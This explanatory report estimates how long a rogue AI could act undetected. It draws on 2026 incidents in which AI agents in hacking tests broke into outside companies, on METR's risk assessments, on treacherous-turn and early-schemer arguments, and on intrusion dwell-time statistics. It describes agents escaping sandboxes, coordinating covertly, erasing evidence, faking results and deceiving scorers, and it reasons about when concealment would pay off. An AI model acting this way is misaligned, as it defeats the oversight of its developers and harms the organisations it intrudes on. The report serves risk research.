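# How long a rogue AI could act before people recognized it

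## What must be noticed, and when the clock starts

A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and operators did not authorize and that is outside their effective control. This report is about how long one could act before anyone knew, which has received less attention than whether one could arise and what harm it could do. People would first have to notice that something was wrong, then establish that an AI was the cause, rather than a human attacker or a broken program. The recognition delay is the time from the first harmful act until the people responsible accept that an AI is acting outside human control. No one has measured this delay for a true rogue AI. The evidence comes from related fields, mainly computer security, and from a few incidents in 2026 in which AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out computer tasks on their own) broke into the systems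 of real companies.

A hypothetical case shows how hard it can be to tell that an AI is responsible for suspicious activity. The administrator of a freight company finds that the account of an engineer on leave has logged in to a storage server at three in the morning for eleven nights in a row. Nothing is missing. A criminal may have bought the engineer's password, the engineer may be copying files before moving to a competitor, or a backup program may be using old credentials and running at the wrong hour. An AI agent may also be using the account. It could be the company's own scheduling assistant, which found the password in a shared folder, or an agent running on someone else's computers. The log entries could look the same in all four cases. The administrator changes the password and the logins stop. If the backup program was the cause, the problem is solved. If the cause was an agent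 running elsewhere, the company has blocked one way in but still doesn't know what used it, and nobody is looking for the machine the agent runs on.

### Two senses of "rogue"

Under the strict definition above, a system is rogue only if its ends are unauthorized and its developers and operators cannot effectively stop or correct it. The press mostly uses the word more loosely. The Week (2026) calls an agent rogue once it has gone outside its intended boundaries, through a bug or a gap in its safety training, and has begun to use its tools for something its creators never approved. An agent can meet this looser definition while working on the task it was given, and while an engineer could switch it off at any moment.

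"Unsanctioned action" is a more exact term for the loose sense. It means an act by an AI agent outside the scope people set for it, whether or not the agent has aims of its own. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by the AI safety organization Apollo Research, distinguishes a system's affordances, which are the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, from its permissions, which are its authorizations to use them. An unsanctioned action uses an affordance without permission. In the freight company, the password in the shared folder is an affordance of the scheduling assistant, though nobody had thought of it as one.

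Writers have described the incidents of 2026 both as AI going rogue and as the result of human decisions. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models, during a test of their hacking skills, had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The headline of Fatimah (2026), *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, attributes the word "rogue" to the company, but the statements in the article refer to a security incident and to models trying to solve a test problem. A month later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) referred to dangerous actions that no human directed and called the episode a "warning shot", meaning a limited, visible incident that alerts people before a catastrophic one. An article in The National Interest (2026) argued that each step went back to a human decision that others could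 have reviewed, since people had lowered the models' safety limits for the test, designed the test environment, and supplied the tool through which the agents reached the internet.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth raised a similar objection about a second group of incidents, in which Anthropic's models broke into outside organizations during hacking tests. Ahmed (2026), in *'Going rogue'*, quotes Seth's view that the agents were doing exactly what people had told them to do. Seth is right that the models were told to break into something, but nobody told them to attack real companies. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, so these incidents don't meet the first condition of the strict sense. The OpenAI case comes closer, because some agents drifted from their own test problems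 to collecting access for the group. Even there, OpenAI began shutting down the test runs once its staff saw what was happening, so the agents were outside effective control mainly while nobody knew about them.

None of these cases is a clear example of a rogue AI in the strict sense. They are still useful for estimating delay, because victims see what an agent does but not why, and an intrusion by an overzealous agent leaves much the same log entries as one by an agent with its own plans. They are weaker evidence about a system that is trying to stay hidden. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its own cases. But according to Ahmed, agents in one test run by the UK government's AI Security Institute erased the evidence of what they had done.

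Policy documents tend to use "loss of control" rather than "rogue". Apollo Research points out that the phrase appears in California's Senate Bill 53, a US Senate bill and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but that policymakers still lack a shared understanding of it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research institute RAND, applies it when human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), uses a stricter definition, which requires that the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert the outcome. A break-in that ends when the test ends could arguably meet RAND's definition,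 but it would not meet IST's.

The evaluation organization METR uses another term, "rogue deployment". Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) defines this as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The term is convenient for questions about delay because its definition includes people's ignorance and leaves out the agents' aims.

### Misuse, misalignment and accident

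People can know that an AI did something without knowing why. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, sorts the routes to harm into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Structural risks are a broad remaining category that includes harms arising between many people and many AI systems, and they matter little here. Any of the other three can produce the freight company's eleven logins.

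Misuse is harm an AI does because a person directed it to, as when an extortionist tells an agent to get into the server. Misalignment means that an AI's goals, or its ways of pursuing them, differ from what its developers intend. The scheduling assistant would be misaligned if it took the engineer's password because it could not finish the timetable without one. A mistake, or accident, involves no adversary, as when an employee pastes the wrong server address into the assistant's instructions. Only misalignment leads towards a rogue AI in the strict sense, and even a misaligned assistant would not be rogue if the staff could turn it off.

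The categories are harder to separate in practice. In July 2026 Anthropic judged its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because a misconfiguration had left the test machines on the open internet while the instructions told the models they had no access to it. But by September it had concluded that the models had explained away evidence that their targets were real and had pursued the task recklessly, and it classed both as misalignment. Anthropic had the full transcripts of its own models to work from, whereas a freight company would have only a login record.

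### Five steps

The recognition delay breaks down into five events:

1. The first harmful act, which starts the clock.
2. The first signal: the earliest alert or observation that could have revealed the activity, whether or not anyone understood it.
3. Detection, the moment someone knows that unauthorized activity is under way.
4. Attribution to an AI. Attribution in general means establishing who or what carried out an act, and on whose behalf.
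5. Recognition, when responsible people accept that an AI is acting outside human control, followed by a decision about what to do.

If t₁ to t₅ are the times of these events, the recognition delay is t₅ − t₁, minus the time the decision takes after recognition. Each interval depends on different people and different evidence, so a short time at one step is weak evidence that the next will be short.

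The starting point is also open to dispute. In the OpenAI case, an agent left its first unauthorized note for other agents on May 12, and the agents first broke into an outside company's service on July 9. Counting from the break-in instead of the note moves the start eight weeks later. If only harm to outsiders counts, the first signal can come before the first harmful act, which is the best case for the defenders if someone understands the signal.

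People often see a rogue AI's activity without recognizing what it is. OpenAI acknowledges that an internal team saw some of the agents' activity in late May, and that the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know what it meant. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, one of the researchers interviewed in IST's *Q&A* (2026), says that people often dismiss such behaviour in commercial systems as "glitches". The freight company's administrator could also dismiss the backup program's behaviour as a glitch, and would usually be right.

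A rogue AI's action can be detected and stopped without anyone asking whether an AI was responsible. During one of the Anthropic tests, a model published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public registry of Python code. The package ran on 15 real systems and stayed up for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it automatically. The removal did not require anyone to ask what had written the package, and Anthropic found out only in late July, when it searched 141,006 test runs after reading about OpenAI's trouble. The UK institute's incident was somewhat similar. A volunteer who maintained an open-source project refused malicious code that an agent had submitted under invented identities, and a maintainer can refuse bad code without knowing whether a person wrote it.

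The steps can also happen out of order or be taken by different parties. Two of the organizations that Anthropic's models broke into had noticed nothing until the company told them, so they learned of the intrusion and its source at the same time. Hugging Face worked out that an AI agent had attacked it, but didn't learn whose agent it was until several days later. Until then, it didn't know on whose behalf the agent had acted, which determines whether the case is misuse. That gap would matter a good deal to a government. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Proper attribution emerged as a key need before they could shape an international response.

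Even when all of this goes well, recognition can still fail because nobody is required to act on an analyst's finding. Somani and colleagues found no consensus on the best warning signs of a loss of control, and no clear threshold at which such an incident should trigger an emergency response. An official who received a correct report would therefore have no agreed rule for when to act on it.

### Borrowed measures

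Security specialists have long measured one part of this sequence, called dwell time, which is the number of days between an intruder's first access to a network and the intruder's detection. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the yearly survey by Google's incident-response firm, puts the median at 14 days for the intrusions it investigated in 2025, and at 122 days for espionage. Dwell time ends at the third step. It starts with a break-in, but an AI agent working inside a company may never need to break in, because the company gave it access. For such an agent, the count has to start with the first harmful act.

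The intruders who stay longest in a network are usually advanced persistent threats (APTs), which are skilled, well-resourced groups that remain hidden for a long time. *Advanced persistent threat*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, adds that such an adversary pursues its objectives repeatedly, adapts to defenders' resistance and is determined to keep its access. This definition doesn't require the adversary to be human, but the term ordinarily refers to human groups, and TechTarget's *What is an advanced persistent threat (APT)?* describes the attacks as manual work, more commonly initiated by nation-states. APTs are the nearest historical comparison for a capable AI that tries to stay hidden, but most APTs have a state behind them, and investigators know roughly which states to suspect.

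A long intrusion can also outlast the record of how it began, because many organizations keep their logs for 90 days. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) notes that some intruders stay for more than a year, and that their victims can then no longer tell how the intruders first got in. Investigators of a rogue AI might likewise establish that it was present but be unable to tell how long it had been there or what else it had done.

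### What a system could gain in the meantime

The length of the delay matters because an uncontrolled system may use the time to become harder to stop. It could gain access to more systems, since one stolen password often opens a system that holds others. It could acquire money or computing power. It could also copy itself to machines its developers do not run, and shutting down the original would not stop those copies. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may not work if an AI has gained significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

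The evidence for these three gains is uneven. Access can grow quickly. In the hour that the PyPI package was public, the model obtained a security company's credentials, which it then used to get further into that company's systems. The same model tried and failed to find money for a phone number. Anthropic saw no model copy itself out in the three incidents it disclosed in July. METR examined the agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026, and judged that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make one highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected that robustness to increase substantially within months.

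A long delay before discovery does not always do damage. In August 2026, Anthropic discovered another incident that dated from January, about seven months earlier, and it mentions no harm that grew in the meantime. This is probably because the agent had a task and a test run that ended. Such an agent stops by itself, so the delay mostly means that the victim makes repairs later. A rogue AI in the strict sense would have no such end point, and the number of days would matter less than whether people could still undo what it had done. IST bases its five warning levels on this. At the third level people can still intervene and correct course, but at the fourth that ability may be starting to break down.

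## Arguments for a long hidden period and for early exposure

Until 2026 there were few incidents to study, so most writing on how long a rogue AI could stay hidden was strategic argument. Writers imagined a system whose goals its developers would not accept, and reasoned about what it would do if it understood its situation. Some concluded that it would hide until nobody could stop it. Others expect that the first systems to act against their developers will do so badly, and that people will catch them early.

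### The treacherous turn

The best-known argument for long concealment comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). It responds to a proposal to keep a new AI in a closed test environment, watch it over many trials, and release it only if it behaves well. According to Danaher's *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), Bostrom argues that a sufficiently intelligent AI with unfriendly goals will realize that friendly behaviour serves those goals best while people can still stop it, and will reveal its aims only once it is "strong enough that human opposition is ineffectual". Bostrom calls this change the treacherous turn. He adds that such an AI might hide some of its abilities, or even accept its own destruction if it expected the engineers to build a similar system with similar goals.

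In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky imagines a great many AIs that are about as capable as skilled people, rather than superhumanly intelligent. He supposes that training such a system takes about 10³⁰ computing operations and running it takes about 10¹⁴ per second. The computing power that trained it could then run it for 10¹⁶ seconds, or roughly 300 million years, which is enough to run several hundred million copies for a year each. Most of the copies do their jobs well while they wait for a chance to act together, so people give them more to do. Karnofsky compares them to a population before a civil war that doesn't revolt until it sees that it could win. He expects people to catch individual AIs stealing or lying before then, but he doesn't expect this to make the world stop using AI.

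The argument needs at least four premises:

1. Foresight: the system understands that people would stop it if they knew its goals, and plans accordingly.
2. Patience: it gains more by waiting than by acting now.
3. Skill at secrecy: it can keep up appearances through tests, monitoring and investigations for as long as necessary.
4. Coordination: if there are many copies, none of them acts too soon or gives the others away.

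Karnofsky assumes that the AIs have a hostile goal and coordinate with each other, and asks what would follow. He doesn't defend all of these assumptions.

A system could wait in two ways, which affect the recognition delay differently. It could behave well until it was strong enough. The delay would then begin only with its first harmful act, and the logs would contain nothing to find before that. People might recognize the act within hours, but too late. Alternatively, the system could act quietly while it waited, by collecting access or running extra copies of itself. The delay would then begin with these quiet acts, which leave traces, so a long delay would mean that people had missed or misunderstood the traces.

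Danaher objects that Bostrom's argument may prove too much. He compares it to sceptical theism, the view that apparently pointless suffering is no evidence against God, because God may have reasons that humans cannot grasp. Both arguments block an ordinary inference from how things seem to how they are. If good behaviour can always be a trick, it isn't clear how many successful trials would convince Bostrom that an AI was safe.

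A clean record is no help in telling a deceptive system from an honest one only if the deceptive system never slips, because both are then equally likely to produce it. If a deceptive system would visibly slip in one trial out of a hundred, its chance of getting through 500 independent trials without a slip is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1 percent. A clean record would then be strong evidence against that kind of deceiver. How long a system could hide therefore depends heavily on how often it makes mistakes, which researchers can at least partly measure.

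### Why the first attempts might be clumsy

The argument for early exposure is that companies release a series of gradually improving AI systems, and some will probably be capable enough to attempt rogue action before any is capable enough to get away with it. The systems that act first will also tend to be those that most overrate their chances, much as the winner of an auction has often overvalued the lot. A careful system would allow for this and hold back, but weaker systems lack the judgment to do so. *Preparing for a warning shot* (2026) notes that early AI safety arguments often assumed AI would go quickly from seeming safe to defeating humanity, without meaningful warning. It considers that assumption weaker now, partly because AI systems have turned out to be very good at some things and poor at others.

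Large numbers of copies also give people more chances to catch a mistake. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* (2026) reports OpenAI's own figures from testing GPT-5.6 Sol on its employees' real coding tasks. In about 1 task in 400, the model did something that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service. If the tasks were independent, the chance of 1,000 tasks without such an act would be about 8 percent. OpenAI attributes the behaviour to overeagerness and a loose reading of instructions, so the figure measures carelessness in a model that was not trying to hide, and one that was might be more careful.

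However, copies of the same model are not independent, because they tend to make similar choices when given similar instructions. In *Ajeya Cotra* (2026), a Dwarkesh Podcast interview about the July attack on Hugging Face, host Dwarkesh Patel suggests this as one reason none of the agents involved reported the others. If the copies are that alike, it is likely that either nearly all of them would keep a secret or almost none would. This makes both a very long and a very short hidden period more likely than the simple calculation implies.

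### What METR found about secrecy

The best evidence on foresight and secrecy comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, whose assessment ran from February 16 to March 16, 2026. The four participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored them.

METR judged that agents could start a small rogue deployment but not a highly robust one. Its *Progress Report* (2026) explains that this meant the agents could not have hidden a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or kept it going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. This is reassuring about what happens once a company suspects something, but less so about the time before that, because a company has to notice something odd before it investigates.

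METR also collected 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* (2026), these include escapes from test environments, faked results and attempted cover-ups. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, though, METR knew of no agent that had taken an egregious step to gain long-term power.

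This record fits reckless systems better than patient ones. An agent that hides a shortcut from its grader has some foresight, but only about the next check. A system with a plan for the coming years would be foolish to draw attention to itself by cheating on a programming test. A more patient system could exist among the reckless ones, since the 44 cases include only those that somebody noticed, and nobody knows how many others there were.

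The closest thing to a direct estimate of a rogue AI's dwell time comes from David Rein, who spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a malicious Claude. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), Rein thought a single rogue action might well escape notice. But achieving anything significant would take many actions, and he estimated that the company would catch the model within a few days, or weeks at most. The company could then reverse most of what the model had done. This is one expert's judgment about one company and the models of early 2026. The OpenAI case only partly supports his estimate, because staff saw some of the agents' activity weeks before the company's leaders understood it. Rein may therefore be about right on how long detection takes but underestimate the time needed for recognition.

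80,000 Hours attributes the low robustness to the number of steps a hidden deployment has to get right in a row. The models were poor at this kind of planning. When Rein gave models 32 strategies for getting around oversight, half of them good and half bad, Anthropic's best models did little better than chance at telling the good from the bad. But a long chain of steps can become feasible quite suddenly. A system that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete 100 steps about 37 percent of the time, while one that gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time will complete them about 90 percent of the time. These figures are only illustrative, but they may help explain why METR could find robustness low in March and still expect it to rise substantially within months.

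The companies cooperated on the condition that they could withdraw without public notice and redact private information. METR says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, but these conditions and omissions, if they had any effect, probably made the companies look somewhat safer than they were.

### Whether waiting pays

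Bostrom's AI can wait because it will still exist when the time comes to act, but current models cannot count on that because their developers replace them, often within months. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) considers such a system. A schemer is a misaligned AI that pursues its goals strategically and hides them. An early schemer has no more than about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control over the future, and it should expect a more capable successor to replace it. Waiting helps its goals only if the successor, or a later system, takes power and is willing to serve those goals.

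Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds now, q the chance that a successor takes power later, and s the chance that this successor would serve the early system's goals. Ignoring the consequences of getting caught, the system should act now only if p is greater than q × s. If p is 0.5 percent and q is 30 percent, waiting is better whenever s is above about 1.7 percent. That threshold is low, so the prospect of replacement does not by itself give a system reason to act early. The choice depends on how closely the successor's goals would match its own.

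Redwood Research doubts that an early misaligned system's goals would closely match its successor's. They might match by chance, but this is unlikely if training can produce a wide range of goals. The early system might hope that its successor would reward it for its help, but it cannot negotiate with something that doesn't exist yet. It could try to influence the successor's training, but it would have to do so secretly, and the company has already failed at the same task while working openly. A successor with the same goals would not help a system that cares only about its own survival or welfare. Such a system may choose to act now, even with a poor chance of success, because it expects to have no chance later.

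A system with little to gain from waiting may still never expose itself. In Redwood's fictional example, a misaligned model in 2028 occasionally sabotages safety research but finds no opportunity worth the risk of getting caught. Within months its company deploys a stronger misaligned model, which eventually leads to a takeover. The company never learns that the earlier model was misaligned. Redwood suggests offering such systems compensation for revealing their misalignment, in which case the first sign of it might be the AI's own confession.

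The pace of AI development also affects whether a rogue AI would act early or wait. According to TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), a later METR study found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Faster progress gives each model less time to act for itself before it is replaced. But if a model expects its successors to share its goals, faster progress also shortens the wait for one that could succeed.

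### Whether copies would keep a secret

When Karnofsky wrote, coordination was the premise with the least evidence. The July attack provided some. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and some risked failing their own tasks to help the group. This shows that copies can organize themselves without anyone planning it. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 471*, worries that AI systems coordinate better and much faster than humans. But Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who investigated the attack, says in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview that although agents took risks when the group stood to gain a lot, several declined when the benefit was small.

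Coordination also makes secrecy harder, because it usually requires communication. The agents left some 70,000 messages that investigators could read afterwards. Copies similar enough to act alike without exchanging messages would leave less evidence, but they would have difficulty dividing up a complicated plan.

### Cotra's reassessment

Cotra, who helped lead METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, was considerably more worried about hidden deployments by the end of August 2026, after the investigation of the July attack. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, she says AI agents may already be able to set up a covert, lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company. If they can't, she thinks it quite likely that they will be able to within six months, by around the end of February 2027, unless security improves dramatically.

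Cotra's forecast is compatible with METR's finding about the agents of early 2026, but it rests on different evidence. METR drew on tests and private information from four companies, while Cotra gives a personal judgment, heavily influenced by one incident at one company. She also says the answer depends on each company's security, which she can't fully assess.

The agents took little trouble to hide from people, but they worked hard to deceive an automated scorer that they believed would check their work. Cotra thinks this was probably because of what they happened to have read about the test, and that they might have tried as hard to deceive people if they had expected people to check. No outside researcher can test this now, because OpenAI has withdrawn the main model involved. If she is right, the conspicuous activity that exposed the agents in July is a poor guide to how soon people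 would notice the next group.

METR tentatively planned to repeat its assessment in late 2026, but by early December it had apparently not published a second one. That month, the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

### Whether a warning shot would shorten the next delay

Catching one clumsy rogue AI does not expose others that hide better. Such a warning shot can shorten later delays in recognition only if people respond to it, for example by monitoring more closely or taking strange behaviour more seriously. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that they would. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the signs are unlikely to be clear. People can dismiss each escape attempt as rare or contrived, and by the time AIs try harder, people are used to such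 attempts. A disaster clumsy enough to serve as a warning would almost have to come from a fairly weak AI, so people might blame the AI's weakness and conclude that the solution was smarter AI.

Their main precedent is COVID-19, which did not lead governments to restrict research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though a laboratory leak remained a possible cause. Soares (2022) had already made this argument in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, and considered the reply that governments might do better if senior advisers favoured sensible measures. The comparison is weaker for detection than for regulation, because an AI company can change its own monitoring within days of a bad incident, while banning a field of research requires a political decision.

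*Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) lists conditions that an event must meet to produce an effective response. Among other things, it must come early enough, be sudden and surprising, and turn people against further AI development. People must also believe that AI caused it, so an unrecognized rogue AI cannot serve as a warning shot, however much harm it does. The authors think that a pandemic would probably not meet this last condition, since investigators often cannot settle where a pathogen came from, let alone whether an AI helped to design it. A cyberattack would be more likely to meet it, because the speed of the work or the AI developer's records may reveal the AI's involvement. They conclude that there may never be a warning shot that leads to an adequate response.

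The July attack met the condition about cause, since OpenAI disclosed what its models had done. Opinions differ on the other conditions. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* (2026) suggests that the attack could be the jolt society needs, while 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* (2026) says that it raised international concern but received too little attention. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026) says that little about the hack was new. If so, the earlier signs had been available to anyone who was looking, and the main change in July was that people took notice.

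A response to a warning shot can also make the next system harder to catch. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Cotra describes how a company that finds misbehaviour may withdraw the model and try a slightly different training method, which may only hide the problem. Similarly, if a monitor catches some of the cheating during training and the company discards only those runs, training still rewards the cheating that the monitor missed. Cotra would rather have companies remove the training tasks that reward cheating and keep their monitoring tools separate from their training tools.

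## What intrusion statistics show about time to detection

Statistics on human intruders offer a rough check on David Rein's judgment that Anthropic would catch a rogue Claude within a few days, or weeks at most. The best-known statistics come from M-Trends, Mandiant's annual summary of the break-ins it investigated. In the latest edition, half of the intruders stayed hidden for two weeks or less, which seems to support Rein's estimate. But spies, and North Koreans who had taken remote jobs under false names, typically stayed hidden for about four months, and they resemble a concealed AI more than most criminals do.

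All of these figures describe intrusions by human attackers. Kutscher, a vice president at Mandiant, does not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches.

### How Mandiant counts the days

Mandiant counts the dwell time in each case from the earliest evidence of the intruder, then reports the median, the middle value when the cases are ordered by length. The median describes the typical case well but doesn't show how long the longest cases last. If an intruder who stayed for two years had stayed for ten, the median would be the same.

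Mandiant gives the whole series in the 2026 edition, along with the share of victims who found the intrusion themselves:

| Year | Median dwell time (days) | Victims who found it themselves |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | 6% |
| 2012 | 243 | 37% |
| 2013 | 229 | 33% |
| 2014 | 205 | 31% |
| 2015 | 146 | 47% |
| 2016 | 99 | 53% |
| 2017 | 101 | 62% |
| 2018 | 78 | 59% |
| 2019 | 56 | 47% |
| 2020 | 24 | 59% |
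| 2021 | 21 | 53% |
| 2022 | 16 | 37% |
| 2023 | 10 | 46% |
| 2024 | 11 | 43% |
| 2025 | 14 | 52% |

The median time to detection fell by about 97 percent between 2011 and 2025, but the figures for those two years cover different kinds of cases. Mandiant's *M-Trends* on the break-ins of 2011 drew mainly on criminal and economic espionage incidents. If spies made up most of that sample, it is fairer to compare the 416 days in 2011 with the 122 days that Mandiant now reports for espionage, a fall of about 70 percent. Even this comparison is loose, because the 2011 cases also included credit card data theft.

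Some of the improvement is real, because very long intrusions have become rarer too. About a fifth of cases in 2018 had lasted more than a year, compared with 6 percent in 2025.

### Why the median rose again

Mandiant gives two explanations for the rise from 11 to 14 days. The report attributes it largely to long-term espionage and North Korean IT workers, which would mean the mix of cases changed. Kutscher's announcement of the report says the rise probably reflects intruders' growing skill at evading defences, which would mean similar intruders became harder to find.

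Other figures also point to the change in mix. Espionage groups made up 16 percent of the groups Mandiant encountered in 2025, up from 8 percent, while the share of groups seeking money fell from 55 to 41 percent. The share of intrusions that lasted more than six months fell from 13.4 to 11.6 percent, while the share that lasted between a week and six months grew.

A change of three days may also be partly noise. The median rose from 10 to 12 days in the Americas and from 6 to 15 in Asia and the Pacific, but fell from 27 to 20 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Mandiant's percentages for Asia and the Pacific are consistent with a sample as small as 51 cases, in which a few long espionage cases can move the median by several days.

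### Spies and false employees

In 2025, the North Korean IT workers went undetected for a median of 122 days, the same as the spies, and several went undetected for more than a year. Their pay goes to the North Korean government, and Mandiant classes them as insiders.

An AI agent that misbehaves inside the company that uses it, like the freight company's scheduling assistant, is in much the same position as one of these workers. It has a company account, it does at least some of its assigned work, and most of its log entries look normal. An agent that breaks in from someone else's computers is closer to a spy.

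The comparison with the workers could overstate or understate how long an AI would go unnoticed. A false employee who only wants a salary has little reason to do anything conspicuous, whereas an AI that was collecting passwords or computing power would have to do more and would leave more traces. But colleagues can meet an employee on a video call and ask about a previous job. An AI's developer has its models' transcripts instead, while a company that only uses the AI may not have them.

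### Who notices first

In 2025, 52 percent of the victims found the intrusion themselves. Outside organizations, such as the police or a security company, told another 34 percent, and the remaining 14 percent learned of it from the attacker, usually through a ransom note. In 2011, outsiders told 94 percent of the victims. The share of victims who found the intrusion themselves has risen unevenly since then, reaching 62 percent in 2017 but falling to 37 percent by 2022.

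The median was 9 days when victims found the intrusion themselves, 7 when the attacker told them, and 25 when an outside organization told them (a chart in the same report gives 26). Outside organizations apparently took about as long in 2025 as in 2024. *M-Trends 2025* (Kutscher, 2025) put the 2024 median at 26 days for outside organizations and 5 for attackers. The 2026 report describes the 25 days as a significant increase from 11 days in 2024, but this comparison is probably wrong because the 11-day figure seems to combine outside organizations and attackers.

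Outsiders mostly get the cases that a company's own staff have already missed, and those cases are older by the time anyone reports them. So we also can't conclude that staff are almost three times as fast as outsiders.

A rogue AI that wanted to stay hidden would not send a ransom note. An outside organization could still warn the victim, but usually only if it had come across the same intruder elsewhere or had seen the stolen data. The AI's developer might be best placed to warn the victim, as Anthropic was when it told two organizations about break-ins they had not noticed.

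### Which way the biases run

The pooled median underestimates how long intruders who want to stay hidden can go undetected, because it includes ransomware cases. Ransomware criminals lock up a company's data and then have to reveal themselves to demand payment. In 44 percent of the ransomware cases in 2025, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attacker, and the median in those cases was five days. That figure measures how long the criminals needed to prepare, and is weak evidence of how good the victims were at finding them.

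This effect has probably influenced the trend. In 2023, the median fell from 16 to 10 days while ransomware's share of incidents rose from 18 to 23 percent. In a press release carried by Medianet (2024), Mandiant named the rise in ransomware as a likely cause of the drop. Google Cloud also mentioned ransomware as a factor, though it called the shorter dwell time "a big win for defenders".

By 2025, however, ransomware had fallen to 13 percent of investigations. Intrusions lasted more than 30 days in 38 percent of all cases and in 41 percent of cases without ransomware. Interpolating between the published ranges puts the median without ransomware at roughly 16 days. Ransomware therefore explains only a small part of the gap between 14 days and 122, because victims also found most of the other intruders fairly quickly.

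Mandiant's figures cover only the cases it investigates, and SecurityWeek points out that they are not complete or accurate statistics for the whole world. Companies don't call in Mandiant when antivirus software removes a malicious file within a minute, so the sample leaves out many quick detections, which makes the median longer than it would be for all intrusions. But companies that can afford Mandiant probably also watch their networks better than most, which makes the median shorter, and the net effect is unknown.

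Infosecurity Magazine's *Median Dwell Time for Hackers Drops to 49 Days* reports that the security firm Trustwave found a median time from intrusion to detection of 80.5 days in 2015 and 49 days in 2016. Mandiant's figures for those years were 146 and 99. Both firms found a rapid decline, but Mandiant's figures are about twice as high, presumably because the firms had different clients. A single firm's figures are therefore better evidence of a trend than of how long intruders stay hidden in general. Trustwave also found that although victims were detecting intruders sooner, the time from intrusion to containment had barely changed.

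The data leave out intrusions that nobody ever finds, so the published median is too short. Nobody knows what proportion of intrusions are never found, but even one in five would change the median considerably. In 2025, 61.6 percent of known intrusions came to light within 30 days. If one in five of all intrusions was never found, only about 49 percent of the total came to light within 30 days, and the true median was slightly more than 30 days, over twice the published figure. If half were never found, the median would have no finite value.

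Missing logs also make dwell time look shorter because investigators count from the earliest surviving evidence. If logs go back only 90 days and no other traces remain, an intrusion that began a year ago may appear to have begun three months ago. This affects the longest cases most. Mandiant found that intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a hidden access program, lasted 393 days on average, more than four times the period that 90-day logs cover.

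For a rogue AI that hides, 14 days is probably too short an estimate, because most of these biases lower the figure. The 122-day figure avoids the ransomware problem, but it too leaves out spies nobody has found.

### If the chance of detection were the same every day

To compare these two medians, suppose that an intruder who is still hidden has the same chance p of detection every day. The chance of remaining hidden after t days is then (1 − p)ᵗ. At the median of M days, this chance is one half, so p = 1 − 0.5^(1/M). A median of 14 days means a chance of about 4.8 percent a day, and a median of 122 days means about 0.57 percent a day.

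| Days since the break-in | Still hidden, 14-day median | Still hidden, 122-day median |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 71% | 96% |
| 30 | 23% | 84% |
| 90 | 1% | 60% |
| 180 | about 0.01% | 36% |
| 365 | practically none | 13% |

The first row matters because a capable attacker can do a lot in a week. According to Google Cloud, Mandiant's red teams, which attack clients' networks to test them, need only five to seven days on average to achieve their objectives. Even at the faster rate of detection, about seven in ten intruders would still be undetected by then.

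The model also shows why early statistics on a new kind of intruder will understate how long it goes undetected. Suppose rogue AIs begin breaking into networks at a steady rate on January 1, and the true median dwell time is 122 days. By the end of December, people would have found about 58 percent of the intrusions. The median dwell time among those would be only about 67 days, little more than half the true figure, because many of the slower cases would not have been found yet. The first survey of such incidents would therefore report too short a dwell time even if it included every known case.

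A constant chance of detection fits Mandiant's data poorly for the whole mix of intruders. With a 14-day median, it would mean that 23 percent of intrusions last more than 30 days and almost none last more than six months. In 2025, the actual shares were 38 percent and 11.6 percent. It would also mean that 29 percent are discovered within a week, but the actual share was 41.5 percent.

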